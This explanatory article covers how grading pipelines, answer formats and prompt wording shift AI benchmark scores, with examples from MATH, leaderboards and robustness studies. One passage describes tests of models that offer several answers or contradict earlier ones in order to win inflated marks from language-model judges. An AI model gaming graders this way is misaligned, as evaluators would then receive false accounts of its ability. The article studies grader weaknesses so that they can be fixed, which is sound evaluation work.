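# How prompt wording, answer format and equivalent solution forms affect AI evaluation scores

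## How a model's response becomes a benchmark score

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers give AI models to measure and compare what they can do. For a language model, which takes in and produces text, the result is usually the percentage of questions it answered correctly. Mathematics suits this kind of testing because most questions have one definite answer, so a program can mark thousands of responses without a human reader.

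A program called the grader decides whether a response is correct by comparing it with the reference answer stored with the question. The grader can mark a response wrong when the model gives the right value in an unexpected form. The score also depends on choices made before grading, such as the wording of the question and the required answer format, so it reflects both the model and the evaluation procedure.

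Benchmark scores are used for model selection, deployment decisions and claims of state-of-the-art performance, among other things (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, 2026). Grading faults can also affect research findings. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) looks for problems that a model solves only when it has more computation, and it at first counted some false improvements because its grader accepted "−2/7" but rejected "k = −2/7". Safety assessments use the same kind of evidence. For example, Anthropic's release document for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model gave fewer failed and borderline responses than Opus 4.8 in a test on election integrity.

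### The steps from question to score

Berriche and colleagues write a benchmark score as a chain of functions, each of which works on the output of the one before:

$S(m) = A(E(I(m, P(D))))$

Here $D$ is the set of questions, $P$ turns each question into a prompt, $I$ runs the model $m$ on the prompts, $E$ extracts and marks the answers, and $A$ combines the marks into a score.

A benchmark might include the question "A bag holds two red and two blue marbles. You draw one at random. What is the probability that it is red?" The reference answer is the text `1/2`. Evaluation software first places the question in a prompt template, the fixed wording and layout around every question in the benchmark. The template might add the instruction "Put your final answer in `\boxed{}`."

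The `\boxed{}` notation comes from LaTeX, a typesetting language mathematicians use to write formulas. A LaTeX command begins with a backslash and is usually followed by its content in braces. `\frac{1}{2}` prints a 1 above a 2, `\dfrac{1}{2}` prints the same fraction in a larger size, and `\boxed{}` draws a frame around its content. Graders use the `\boxed{}` command to find where the answer begins and ends. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) uses it this way in a collection of 12,500 competition problems.

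The model generates a response, often several paragraphs of working with the answer at the end. Answer extraction picks out the text that the grader will treat as the final answer. Many extraction programs try several patterns in turn. The one in *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) takes the contents of the last `\boxed{}`. If there is no box, it takes the text after "the answer is", or the last number in the response if that phrase is missing too.

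Normalisation then rewrites the extracted text in a standard form, for example by deleting spaces and dollar signs or replacing `\dfrac` with `\frac`. Next, an equivalence check tests whether the answer has the same meaning as the reference answer. The simplest check compares the two character by character. A more capable check computes both values or uses computer algebra to test whether the two expressions are equal. The grader marks each question 1 or 0, and the score is the average of these marks.

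Hendrycks and colleagues tried to keep the comparison simple by standardising the format of the reference answers. Probabilities had to be simplified fractions, and polynomials had to run from the highest power down. Their check ignored spaces, accepted answers with or without units, and treated 0.5 and 1/2 as the same number. They expected these rules to cover nearly all the equivalent forms that would occur in practice. A year later, *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) used a prompt whose worked examples all ended with the same sentence, so that the extractor could find the answer. After normalisation, the computer algebra program SymPy tested whether the extracted and reference answers were equal. The SymPy test raised accuracy on MATH by only about 1%, but this was measured on answers taken from a fixed closing sentence. If a model doesn't use that sentence,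 the extractor can miss its answer, leaving SymPy nothing to compare with the reference.

### One question, four correct responses

Suppose that four responses to the marble question end in `\boxed{0.5}`, `Answer: 1/2`, `one half` and `\dfrac{2}{4}`, all of which have the right value. The extractor takes the contents of the last box. If there is no box, it takes the text after "Answer:", and if that is missing too, it takes the last number or fraction. Normalisation then deletes spaces and rewrites LaTeX fractions with a slash. Finally, the grader compares the result with `1/2` as plain text.

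| Response ends in | Extracted | After normalisation | Plain text comparison | Step at which the answer is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `\boxed{0.5}` | `0.5` | `0.5` | rejects | equivalence check |
| `Answer: 1/2` | `1/2` | `1/2` | accepts | none |
| `one half` | nothing | nothing | rejects | extraction |
| `\dfrac{2}{4}` | `\dfrac{2}{4}` | `2/4` | rejects | equivalence check |

All four responses are correct, but the score is 25%. If the equivalence check computes values instead of comparing characters, `0.5` and `2/4` both pass and the score rises to 75%. "One half" still fails because the extractor recognises only digits and LaTeX. If the working had mentioned "4 marbles" shortly before the end, the extractor would have returned 4, and the response would have been misleadingly recorded as a wrong number.

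A stricter extractor that reads only boxed answers would miss three of the four answers, and the plain comparison would reject the remaining `0.5`, leaving a score of zero. Comparing computed values would recover the `0.5` but not the other three, which never reach the equivalence check. So it helps to know where an answer was lost before trying to repair a grader. There is also no way for a program to settle whether `2/4` deserves credit when the template asks for lowest terms.

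Working graders make the same kind of mistake. A manual check in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) found that Math-Verify, a grader from the AI company Hugging Face, failed to match `\dfrac{1}{4}` with `\frac{1}{4}`. A second grader matched the fractions, but both graders rejected a plain `C` where the reference answer was `\text{(C)}`. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a rounding problem, in which a grader penalised "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…".

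### False rejections and false acceptances

A false rejection, which many papers call a false negative, is a correct answer that the grader marks wrong. A false acceptance, which many papers call a false positive, is a wrong answer that the grader marks correct. Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the grader accepts, and specificity is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of such errors in model training, instead uses the false negative rate, which is one minus sensitivity, and the false positive rate, which is one minus specificity.

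If a model answers seven of ten benchmark questions correctly, a perfect grader reports a score of 70%. Rejecting one correct answer lowers the score to 60%, and accepting one wrong answer raises it to 80%. Both errors change the score by ten points, but the first reduces the grader's sensitivity to about 86% (six of seven correct answers accepted), while the second reduces its specificity to about 67% (two of three wrong answers rejected). If the grader makes both errors, it still reports the correct score of 70%, even though it has marked two answers incorrectly.

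Even random grading errors affect some models' scores more than others. At a sensitivity of 90%, a model that answers 90% of the questions correctly loses nine points, while a model that answers 30% correctly loses three, so the gap between them shrinks from 60 points to 54. Random false acceptances also narrow the gap, because the weaker model has more wrong answers that could be accepted. The order stays the same on average as long as the grader accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones, and chance is less likely to reverse it when there are more questions.

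### Errors that follow a model's style of writing

Gupta and Joshi call an error random if, among equally correct answers, it does not depend on the question or the response. They call it systematic if it depends on some property of the response, such as its format. Models tend to write in different ways, so almost all cases of a systematic error can occur in one model's responses.

This can reverse a ranking. Suppose four of the ten questions have fractional answers. One model gets seven questions right and writes its fractions as `1/2`. Another gets eight right, including all four with fractional answers, but writes decimals. A grader that compares text scores the first model at 70% and the second at 40% instead of 80%, so the better model ranks lower. Adding a hundred questions with the same mix would only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

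Something similar happened on the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of models. Its mathematics test used 1,324 hard problems from MATH and required each response to end with a set sentence. According to Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025), DeepSeek models typically put their answers in `\boxed{}`, which the old grader could not parse. When Hugging Face re-evaluated all 3,751 submitted models with Math-Verify, the average score rose by 4.66 points, but DeepSeek's scores almost tripled and the top 20 in mathematics changed thoroughly. Hugging Face made the new grader itself, and higher scores alone don't prove that every newly accepted answer was correct. Still, DeepSeek's scores rose so much, and for such a clear reason, that it is hard to treat the old ranking as a measure of mathematical ability.

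A system can also lose points for how it ends a conversation. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, examined a customer-service benchmark on which nine models had run under two scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and act over many steps). The grader ran only when a conversation formally ended. One scaffold, the Generalist, often closed with a message that did not count as a formal ending, so only 51% of its conversations received a grade, against 98% for the other scaffold. The leaderboard recorded the ungraded conversations as failures. When Liu graded them all, the Generalist's accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.43, and its 13-point deficit became a tie. Most of the gain came from tasks that the benchmark passes whenever the database stays unchanged. That rule is lenient, but it had already applied to the other scaffold.

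Changing the grader does not always change the ranking. In *Benchmark Factory* (2026), a grader built on another family of language models scored the agents about 11.5 points higher but ranked them identically. *MLIRBench* (2026) had a different language model judge 900 stored responses from nine models, and scores rose by between 1.21 and 6.67 points. The top three models kept their places, and below them only models with adjacent ranks swapped places. In both cases, the main difference was that the new grader gave every model higher scores. But the increases in *MLIRBench* varied enough that changing the grader could reverse a lead of two or three points.

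### Finding out why a score changed

Two runs of the same benchmark can give different scores because the model answered differently, because the grader scored the same answers differently, or because someone corrected a wrong reference answer. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) therefore separates errors in the answer key, where the stored answer is wrong, from grading faults, where the stored answer is correct but the grader fails to recognise a match.

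*Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) gives a clear example of each of the first two causes, with the model Qwen3-8B and the 1,319 test questions of GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems. The model scored 0.08% with a limit of eight tokens (words or pieces of words) per response and 93.18% with a limit of 1,024. The scores differed because the responses did, since the lower limit cut off every one. Verma then applied three extraction rules to a single stored set of responses. The scores were 90.37%, 87.87% and 54.59%, and the differences were due entirely to the extraction rules.

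The second procedure, re-scoring, grades the same stored responses again with a different grader, so that only the grader changes. Berriche and colleagues contrast it with re-generation, which produces new responses after a change to an earlier step, such as the prompt. In their audit, the same set of one model's stored responses scored 0.3% when the grader required an exact match and 80.0% when it required only the beginning to match. After they standardised the whole procedure, nine of ten models moved by at least three ranks on at least one benchmark. Standardising required new responses, so this figure reflects changes in both the responses and the grading.

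When a report gives only the first and last scores, it is easy to confuse a change in what the system did with a change in how it was graded. Claude Opus 4.5 went from 42% to 95% on CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers. The benchmark's maintainers describe the stages in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. Rerunning the model with another scaffold raised the score from 42% to 78%. The remaining 17 points came from manually re-grading eight tasks, where the grader had rejected valid results, and from removing one task that nobody could reproduce because its data was no longer online. About two thirds of the rise therefore came from a change in what the system did.

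A single experimental change can affect both a model's reasoning and the grader's ability to recognize a correct answer. *The Format Tax* (2026) measured how much accuracy models lose when they must answer in a structured format. On MATH problems, the extractor repeatedly missed correct answers inside unfamiliar markup, even with SymPy's help, which inflated the apparent loss. The loss was smaller when a language model judged equivalence instead. Without this second grading method, the study would have counted some grading errors as reasoning errors.

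Re-scoring measures how far two graders disagree, but someone has to read a sample of the responses to determine which grader is right. It also requires stored responses. *Benchmark Factory* had not stored its agents' code changes and had to run the agents again before it could test its grader. Even when the responses have been stored, the new grader may misread old files. Liu found that the re-grading command of another agent benchmark, τ²-bench, failed to recognise the type of agent in four stored files and rebuilt the test environment without some of the tools the agent had used. The four scores dropped by between 59 and 82 points, and the command still printed them as ordinary results.

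## Deciding which answers count as the same

An evaluator has to decide which differences between a response and the reference answer matter. If the marble question tests only probability, `2/4` is as good as `1/2`, but if it also tests reducing fractions, `2/4` is incomplete. The evaluator should decide this before writing the prompt, because a model can't be expected to follow a requirement that the prompt leaves out.

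A sensible general rule is to mark what the question asked for, whatever the reference answer looks like. *PHYRD* (2026), a benchmark built from theoretical physics research, follows this rule. Its scorers accept different notation and different valid derivations, but they fail a correct formula given without a derivation if the question asked for one. One question asked for "logarithmic derivatives with respect to N", which could mean derivatives with respect to $N$ or to $\log N$. The scorers accepted either reading if the answer stated its convention and kept to it, and they applied this decision to every model.

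### Hard cases

Mathematics contests have long needed rules about unreduced fractions and similar forms. SUMO's *Acceptable Answer Formats*, the rules of a student contest at Stanford, and ARML's *Some Mathematical Ideas Used in the Competition* (2014), from an American school league, both require lowest terms. ARML also requires removing roots from denominators, so that $4/\sqrt{2}$ becomes $2\sqrt{2}$, but SUMO does not. OpenAI's grader for PRM800K, a dataset of marked solutions to MATH problems, is also strict about fractions. The copy published as Cobi Inc's *math grader* deliberately compares two fractions as text instead of using SymPy to check whether they are equal, so it marks `2/4` wrong when the reference answer is `1/2`.

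Marking an unreduced fraction wrong is fair only if the prompt asks for lowest terms. The fractions 12/36 and 1/3 are the same number, so a benchmark that rejects the first is also testing simplification. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026), an audit of four graders, confuses this rule about form with a fact about value. Its tests treat unreduced fractions as equivalent to reduced ones, but its discussion lists them among "mathematical non-equivalences".

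Decimals need more care, because 0.5 equals 1/2 but 0.33 only approximates 1/3. ARML accepts 3/2, 1½ and 1.5 unless the problem specifies a form. The contest rules in *Acceptable forms of Answers* require fractions in most events and four significant digits in the calculator event. A benchmark that requires a rounded answer should likewise state the number of digits, and its grader should accept any value that rounds to the correct answer. Otherwise the grader can reject a correctly rounded answer, as the one in Anthropic's example did.

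A relative tolerance can let a grader accept wrong whole numbers when the reference answer is large. One of Xin's graders allowed a relative error of one part in 10,000. It accepted any answer that was off by one, but only when the reference answer was 10,000 or more, so 10,001 passed for 10,000. If the question asks for a count, the grader should require the exact integer.

The question determines what a number without a unit or percent sign means. "50%" and "0.5" are the same value, but "50" is correct only if the question asked for a percentage. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) presents IMO-AnswerBench, a set of 400 olympiad problems with short answers. The team added "in degrees" to questions about angles so that models would not answer in radians. Once the question fixes the unit, a grader can safely ignore a missing unit but not a wrong one.

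Order matters in a tuple but not in a set, so the point $(1, 2)$ is different from the point $(2, 1)$, while $\{1, 2\}$ equals $\{2, 1\}$. Models don't always use the right brackets, and a response may list the two roots of an equation as "(1, 2)". Evaluators can avoid this problem by storing the answer's type with the reference answer, so that the grader checks order only when it matters.

Whether a grader should ignore a label such as "k =" depends on the question. "k = 1" should match "1" if the question asked for $k$. But a grader that deletes everything before the equals sign would also accept "m = 1", which may be the value of a different variable. If the question asks for the equation of a line, the "y =" in "y = 2x + 1" is part of the answer.

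In calculus, the usual difficulty is the constant of integration. The functions whose derivative is $x^2$ are $x^3/3 + C$, for any constant $C$, but a response may leave out the $C$. In STACK, a system that marks students' mathematics with computer algebra, question writers can choose whether to require the constant. By default, the integration test gives $x^3/3$ no marks and tells the student to add a constant, as the examples in STACK's *Int* show, but an option described in *Calculus answer tests* waives the requirement. Question writers can also test separately for a correct derivative and for the presence of a constant. *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (2026) uses a prompt that allows the model to omit the constant and forbids decimal approximations.

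Some questions ask only for a change of form. If the question is "Factor $x^2 - 5x + 6$", the reference answer is $(x-2)(x-3)$. The original polynomial equals this for every $x$, so a grader that tests only equivalence gives full credit for copying the polynomial from the question. The factoring test in STACK's *Algebraic Form* therefore checks both that the answer is equivalent and that its factors cannot be split further using rational numbers. Whether a factorization is complete depends on which numbers are allowed. Over the rationals, $(x^2-2)(x^2+2)$ is a complete factorization of $x^4 - 4$, but over the real numbers the first factor splits again into $(x-\sqrt{2})(x+\sqrt{2})$.

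### Answers that restate the question

Copying can also succeed when the question asks for a value. A quiz problem in *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (2026) asks for the sum of this series:

$$\sum_{n=3}^{\infty} \frac{2^{n-1}}{3^{n+3}}$$

The answer is 4/243. If a model writes the series itself in the answer box, the expression equals 4/243, so a grader with computer algebra can accept it after evaluating the series, which was the model's task. This is over-acceptance, or giving credit for an expression that has the right value but does not do what the question asked. The rubric for this quiz, written for AI grading of students' handwritten work, partly guards against this because it gives points for finding the ratio of the series and applying the sum formula. An automatic grader that receives only the final answer needs a rule about what form the answer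 must take.

STACK's designers met this problem in the early 2000s. Its early documentation describes a student who is asked for $\sin(\pi/4)$ and types `sin(pi/4)`, so that the software does the calculation. Whoever writes the question can prevent this by forbidding the word "sin" in the answer, but the ban has to suit the question. SUMO, for example, accepts $\cos(1)$ but rejects $\sin(\pi/10)$, which students should write as $(\sqrt{5}-1)/4$.

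For harder problems, the evaluator can require a closed form, a finite expression built from an agreed list of numbers and functions. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) allows rational and algebraic numbers, constants such as $\pi$ and $e$, elementary functions, and any special function in the Python library mpmath. It forbids unevaluated integrals, infinite series, limits, implicit definitions and decimals presented as exact values.

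Such a list is partly a convention, as the paper acknowledges. Suppose a question asks for $\int_0^1 e^{-x^2}\,dx$. The expression $\frac{\sqrt{\pi}}{2}\,\mathrm{erf}(1)$ counts as a closed form because mpmath includes the error function, erf. But mathematicians define erf by this integral, so the answer comes close to restating the question in permitted notation. An evaluator who wants more than a restatement has to remove erf from the list or choose another question.

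When the answer is a number, a simpler rule is to require a single integer or fraction. SUMO similarly rejects 57 × 61 in favour of 3477, although it accepts 420!, which has more than 900 digits when written out. Whatever the rule, the grader has to apply it to the answer as the model wrote it, because the copied series and 4/243 look the same after simplification.

### Whether format belongs in the score

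A correct response can also ignore a formatting instruction, such as one to put the answer in `\boxed{}`. One view is that such a response should lose marks because following a format is part of being useful. Software that reads a number from a fixed field may fail if it receives a paragraph containing that number. For some abilities, format is clearly part of what the benchmark measures. In *Measuring what Matters*, a review of 445 language model benchmarks, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) mention structured output as one component of a model's ability to act as an agent.

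The opposing view is that a mathematics score should measure only mathematics. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of the benchmarks required structured output formats at least in part, and warn that such requirements can confound the result. They recommend testing formatting skill separately and allowing retries. STACK similarly rejects badly formed input as "invalid" before marking it, so that students can try again without losing marks on a technicality.

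Both views are reasonable for different uses, and an evaluator can serve both by recording two marks for each response. The first says whether the answer is correct, however the model presented it, and the second says whether the response followed the format. Suppose that two models each answer 100 questions:

| Response | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, required format | 63 | 74 |
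| Correct answer, other format | 27 | 1 |
| Wrong answer, required format | 7 | 24 |
| Wrong answer, other format | 3 | 1 |

Model A scores 90% for mathematics and 70% for format, and Model B scores 75% and 98%. A person who reads the answers would prefer Model A, but a program that accepts only the required format would get more correct answers from Model B, 74 out of 100 against 63. The evaluator should also report how many responses are both correct and in the required format, because the two separate scores don't determine that number. With Model A's scores, it could be anything from 60 to 70.

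Marking format and mathematics separately does not remove every effect of the format. *The Format Tax* found that part of the apparent loss in performance came from grading, but a format requirement can also make a model solve fewer problems. To measure mathematical ability alone, the evaluator also has to run the questions without the requirement.

### Question types that make grading easier

Some benchmarks avoid most of these decisions by restricting the answers. Every answer on the AIME, an American school competition that AI evaluations often reuse, is a whole number from 0 to 999. That leaves almost nothing to decide about equivalence, but it limits the possible questions. Bean and colleagues add that the competition bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. Success on these problems would not predict performance with larger numbers.

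Authors can turn other problems into questions with a single number as the answer, as Luong and colleagues did for IMO-AnswerBench. In one original problem, the task was to find all integers $m \ge 2$ with a certain property, and the answer was "All powers of 2 and all odd numbers". In the new version, the task is to count such integers up to 2,000, and the answer is 1009. This answer is easier to mark and hard to guess. However, a model that finds the right description but miscounts scores zero, the same as a model that finds nothing. Luong and colleagues also replaced yes-or-no questions, which a model can guess.

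Even a correct short answer can hide poor reasoning. In another of their tests, OpenAI's model o3 had to find every strictly increasing function that takes all real values and satisfies $g(g(x)) = g(x) + 20x$. It tried only functions of the form $ax + b$, found $5x$ and declared it the only solution. The answer is right, but o3 had not ruled out other kinds of function.

FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics from the research group Epoch AI, allows a wider range of answers, which can be numbers or other mathematical objects that SymPy can represent. Luong and colleagues object that this requirement still limits which problems can be used and makes the result sensitive to small syntax errors. They want a grader to recognise "all real numbers except −4" as the set $(-\infty, -4) \cup (-4, \infty)$, so they use a language model to compare answers.

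Multiple choice removes the equivalence problem, since the model only has to pick an option, but it also shows the model the correct answer. To test how well a model could do from the options alone, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct option without seeing the question (*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*). It reached 41% on MMLU-Pro, a test of many academic subjects with ten options per question, where guessing would give 10%. On the two-option version of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, it reached 83%. In one MMLU-Pro question about entropy, the correct option was "0" and every other option had the unit J/K. These results show that the options contain clues, though a model that also sees the question may not use them.

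### Matching free answers to a reference

Chandak and colleagues propose keeping the questions but hiding the options. The tested model writes its own answer, and a model judge, a language model that sees the reference answer, decides whether the two match. They call this answer matching. To compare it with other methods, they measured how often each method agreed with a trusted mark on the same response, using Scott's π:

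$$\pi = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

$P_o$ is the observed share of agreement, and $P_e$ is the share expected by chance, given how often the two methods mark answers correct. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Correcting for chance matters because a method that marks every answer correct would agree with the truth 70% of the time on a model with 70% accuracy.

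The first test used the hardest level of MATH, with responses from the model Qwen2.5-7B and Math-Verify as the trusted grader.

| Method | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| Choosing the option the model finds most likely as a continuation | 0.07 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Judging each option true or false separately | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as judge, without the reference answer | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-1.7B as judge, with the reference answer | 0.97 |
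| DeepSeek-V3 as judge, with the reference answer | 0.98 |

Access to the reference answer mattered more than the size of the judge. A Qwen model with only 1.7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) did better with the reference than the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek model did without it. A plausible average doesn't show that a method grades individual answers correctly. The true-or-false method put the tested model's accuracy at about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, but the two methods often disagreed about which questions the model had answered correctly. The 0.98 measures agreement with Math-Verify, which is also an imperfect grader.

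For questions answered in words, two of the authors marked responses from four models by hand. They started with 800 questions from MMLU-Pro and all 198 from GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. They kept those that both considered specific enough to answer without options and that had a single correct answer, which left 493 from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA-Diamond. On these, the better model judges agreed with a human about as well as the two humans agreed with each other. Judges that weren't given the reference answer were too generous. Even for the strongest ones, over 80% of errors were wrong answers marked as correct.

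Switching from multiple choice to this method lowered accuracy on the GPQA-Diamond subset by over 20% across models and changed model rankings on both benchmarks. Grading 17 models this way cost no more than multiple choice, because the models wrote longer responses when they saw options.

The evidence is strong for questions with one short answer, but many questions don't have one. The filtering removed over a third of the questions that the authors had checked by hand, and it left relatively few from law, psychology and history. The authors also excluded proofs, programs and translations. The judge's instructions also allow any number within 1% of the reference. This tolerance may suit a physical measurement, but in the counting problem above it would allow 1010 when the answer is 1009.

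Chandak and colleagues did not test whether a model could fool the judge with vague or multiple answers, but Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues (2026) did in *Gaming the Answer Matcher*. They had two models write long answers, offer several answers when unsure, or give the correct answer first and contradict it later. With four judges, these tactics generally lowered the average score. The exception was Gemma-2-2B, a small judge that gave inflated marks on GPQA-Diamond and sometimes accepted every answer in a group.

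They also compared yes-or-no marking with a scale from 0 to 1. On GPQA-Diamond, offering several answers turned a rejected answer into an accepted one in at most 9.4% of cases under yes-or-no marking. On the scale, it raised the mark in 13% to 49% of cases, but any increase counted as a success, so these figures exaggerate the difference between the two methods. The tactics were fixed prompts, and a model trained against a particular judge might find more effective ones.

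### A sample specification

For the series problem, the evaluator could add this instruction to the prompt: "Give the exact value as a single fraction of two integers. It need not be in lowest terms. Put it in `\boxed{}`." The reference answer is `4/243`, and the rules for the grader could be:

| Feature of the response | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Different notation for the fraction | accept | `\dfrac{4}{243}` |
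| Unreduced fraction | accept | `12/729` |
| Label for the requested sum | accept | `S = 4/243` |
| Decimal approximation | reject | `0.01646` |
| Unfinished arithmetic | reject | `(4/729)/(1 - 2/3)` |
| Series, integral or limit | reject | the series copied from the question |
| Several final answers | reject | `4/243 or 4/81` |
| Earlier answer explicitly corrected | mark the corrected answer | "4/81 is wrong; the sum is 4/243" |
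| Correct answer without a box | accept, and record a format failure | "The sum is 4/243." |

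## How much the wording of the prompt moves a score

The sample specification for the series problem asked for "the exact value as a single fraction of two integers". An evaluator could also write "State the sum as one fraction". A model that can solve the problem should solve it either way, but in practice some answers change. Prompt sensitivity is the extent to which a model's results change when the prompt changes but the task stays the same.

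*When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) includes two problems that show how wording can affect a single mark. The model Qwen3-8B answered multiple-choice competition problems in their original wording and in seven rewordings with the same meaning. One problem gives $\sqrt{x+2} = 2$ and asks for $(x+2)^2$. The model chose a wrong option for the original and the right option for all seven rewordings, so a benchmark that used only the original would record a failure on a problem the model can evidently solve. On a harder problem about a complex number, the model got the original right, but across the seven rewordings it chose the correct option twice and the same wrong option three times, and two answers were blank.

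Rewording a prompt can change the marks on many individual questions while leaving a benchmark's total score almost the same, because gains and losses partly cancel when averaged over hundreds of questions. Some of the disagreement about prompt sensitivity comes from studies that measure only the change in total score or only the changes in individual marks.

### How to measure prompt sensitivity

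Evaluators can change the prompt template, which makes the same change to every question, or they can reword each question separately. Either way, the reference answer must still be correct, and the prompt must still contain everything needed to reach it. Replacing "Give the sum as a fraction" with "Give the sum" doesn't meet these requirements if the grader rejects decimals, because the new wording allows an answer that the old one ruled out.

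Even a low rate of rewordings that change the meaning matters, because each question has several variants. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, had language models check whether each rewording kept the meaning, and human annotators agreed with the check on 97–98% of the pairs they examined. But if 2% of rewordings changed the meaning, a question with eight rewordings would have a 15% chance of containing at least one faulty one. The model could then look inconsistent because its answer changed with the meaning of the question.

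The evaluator then runs every variant on the same questions, with the same settings and grader, for every model in the comparison. Suppose that two models get these scores under five templates:

| Template | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 68% |
| 2 | 70% | 69% |
| 3 | 72% | 67% |
| 4 | 69% | 68% |
| 5 | 58% | 68% |
| Mean | 68% | 68% |
| Standard deviation | 5.7 points | 0.7 points |

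The standard deviation measures how far the scores typically lie from their mean. Although the two means are equal, Model A leads by one to five points under the first four templates and trails by ten under the fifth. A report should give the mean, the spread and this change in ranking. The evaluator should also read Model A's responses to template 5. If the model solved the same problems but stopped putting its answers in a box, the extractor needs to be fixed.

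With more than two models, Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar two rankings are:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_k d_k^2}{K(K^2-1)}$$

$K$ is the number of models, and $d_k$ is the number of places model $k$ moves. Identical rankings give 1, and reversed rankings give −1. With six models, swapping two neighbours gives 0.94, and moving one model down three places gives 0.66.

### Early findings

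In 2023 and 2024, Sclar and colleagues changed only the formatting of prompts, such as letter case, spaces and separators. They found large differences in accuracy and argued that evaluators should report the variation across plausible formats, as Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) recount in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*. In a large-scale study, Mizrahi and colleagues (2024) found that paraphrasing the instructions changed both scores and model rankings. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, describe a case in which relabelling the answer options, from labels such as "A:" to labels such as "(1)", reversed the order of four models on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions.

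Running every template on every question soon takes a lot of compute, so Polo and colleagues (2024) developed a method that uses less to estimate the distribution of scores across templates. An evaluator can then report, for example, the score that a model exceeds under 95% of templates, which indicates the risk of a bad result better than the mean does.

In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) varied only the separator between the examples in few-shot prompts. These prompts place a few solved examples before the question, and the evaluator has to choose how to separate them, such as with a comma, a line break or `#`. On MMLU, the choice of separator changed accuracy by as much as 23% in either direction for models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. By choosing the separator, Su and colleagues could put any of the models in first place.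 Larger models were no more robust, but stating in the prompt which separator the examples used helped.

### Brittlebench

The broadest of these studies comes from Meta. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, applied 15 changes to the prompts of existing benchmarks. The changes fall into four groups, shown here on the marble question:

| Kind of change | What it does | Example |
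|---|---|---|
| Word changes | adds typos or spaces, splits or merges words, or deletes common words | "A bag hodls two red and two bleu marbles..." |
| Padding | puts five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at each end | `"""""A bag holds ... red?"""""` |
| Added context | adds a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase | "You are a statistician. A bag holds..." |
| Paraphrase | replaces words, rearranges sentences or rewrites freely | "There are two red and two blue marbles in a bag..." |

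The study covered two commercial models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, and six open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Six of the eight benchmarks were multiple choice: MMLU, ARC, TruthfulQA, MathQA, GPQA and LogiQA. The other two were GSM8K and HumanEval, which consists of short programming tasks.

To check whether the changed questions kept their meaning, Romanou and colleagues concentrated on the four changes most likely to damage a question: typos, deleted words, merged words and split words. GPT-5 compared 2,400 changed questions with their originals and found only five that had lost something essential. These losses came from changes such as splitting the phrase "greater than" or deleting "of" from a statement about quantities. Three experts checked a smaller sample, and their judgments matched GPT-5's in 94% of cases. About 98% of human ratings of the paraphrases were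 4 or 5 on a five-point scale.

This is good evidence that the questions still had the same answers, but not that they were still as easy to read. The default setting gives each word a 50% chance of a typo, which is far more than most users make, so the results are better treated as a stress test than as an estimate of the effect of typos in ordinary use.

The next table shows each model's average accuracy on the original multiple-choice questions across the six benchmarks, and how many points it lost under the most damaging change of each kind.

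| Model | Original accuracy | Word changes | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 74.0% | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5% | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.5% | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.7% | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7% | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | none |
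| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | none |

These are worst cases, and a typical change lowered scores less. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 6.5 points when the text contained random runs of spaces, but only 0.2 points when the extra spaces surrounded punctuation. The paper's headline drop of about 21% is also a worst case. It came from adding five quotation marks to each end of the prompt, which cut Llama 3.1 8B's score from 43.5% to 21.9%.

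Paraphrasing is the change closest to how people naturally vary a question. Only GPT-5 lost more than 1.2 points from it, and the two Llama 3.1 models scored higher. But GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues suggest that it may have made the questions easier by standardising their language.

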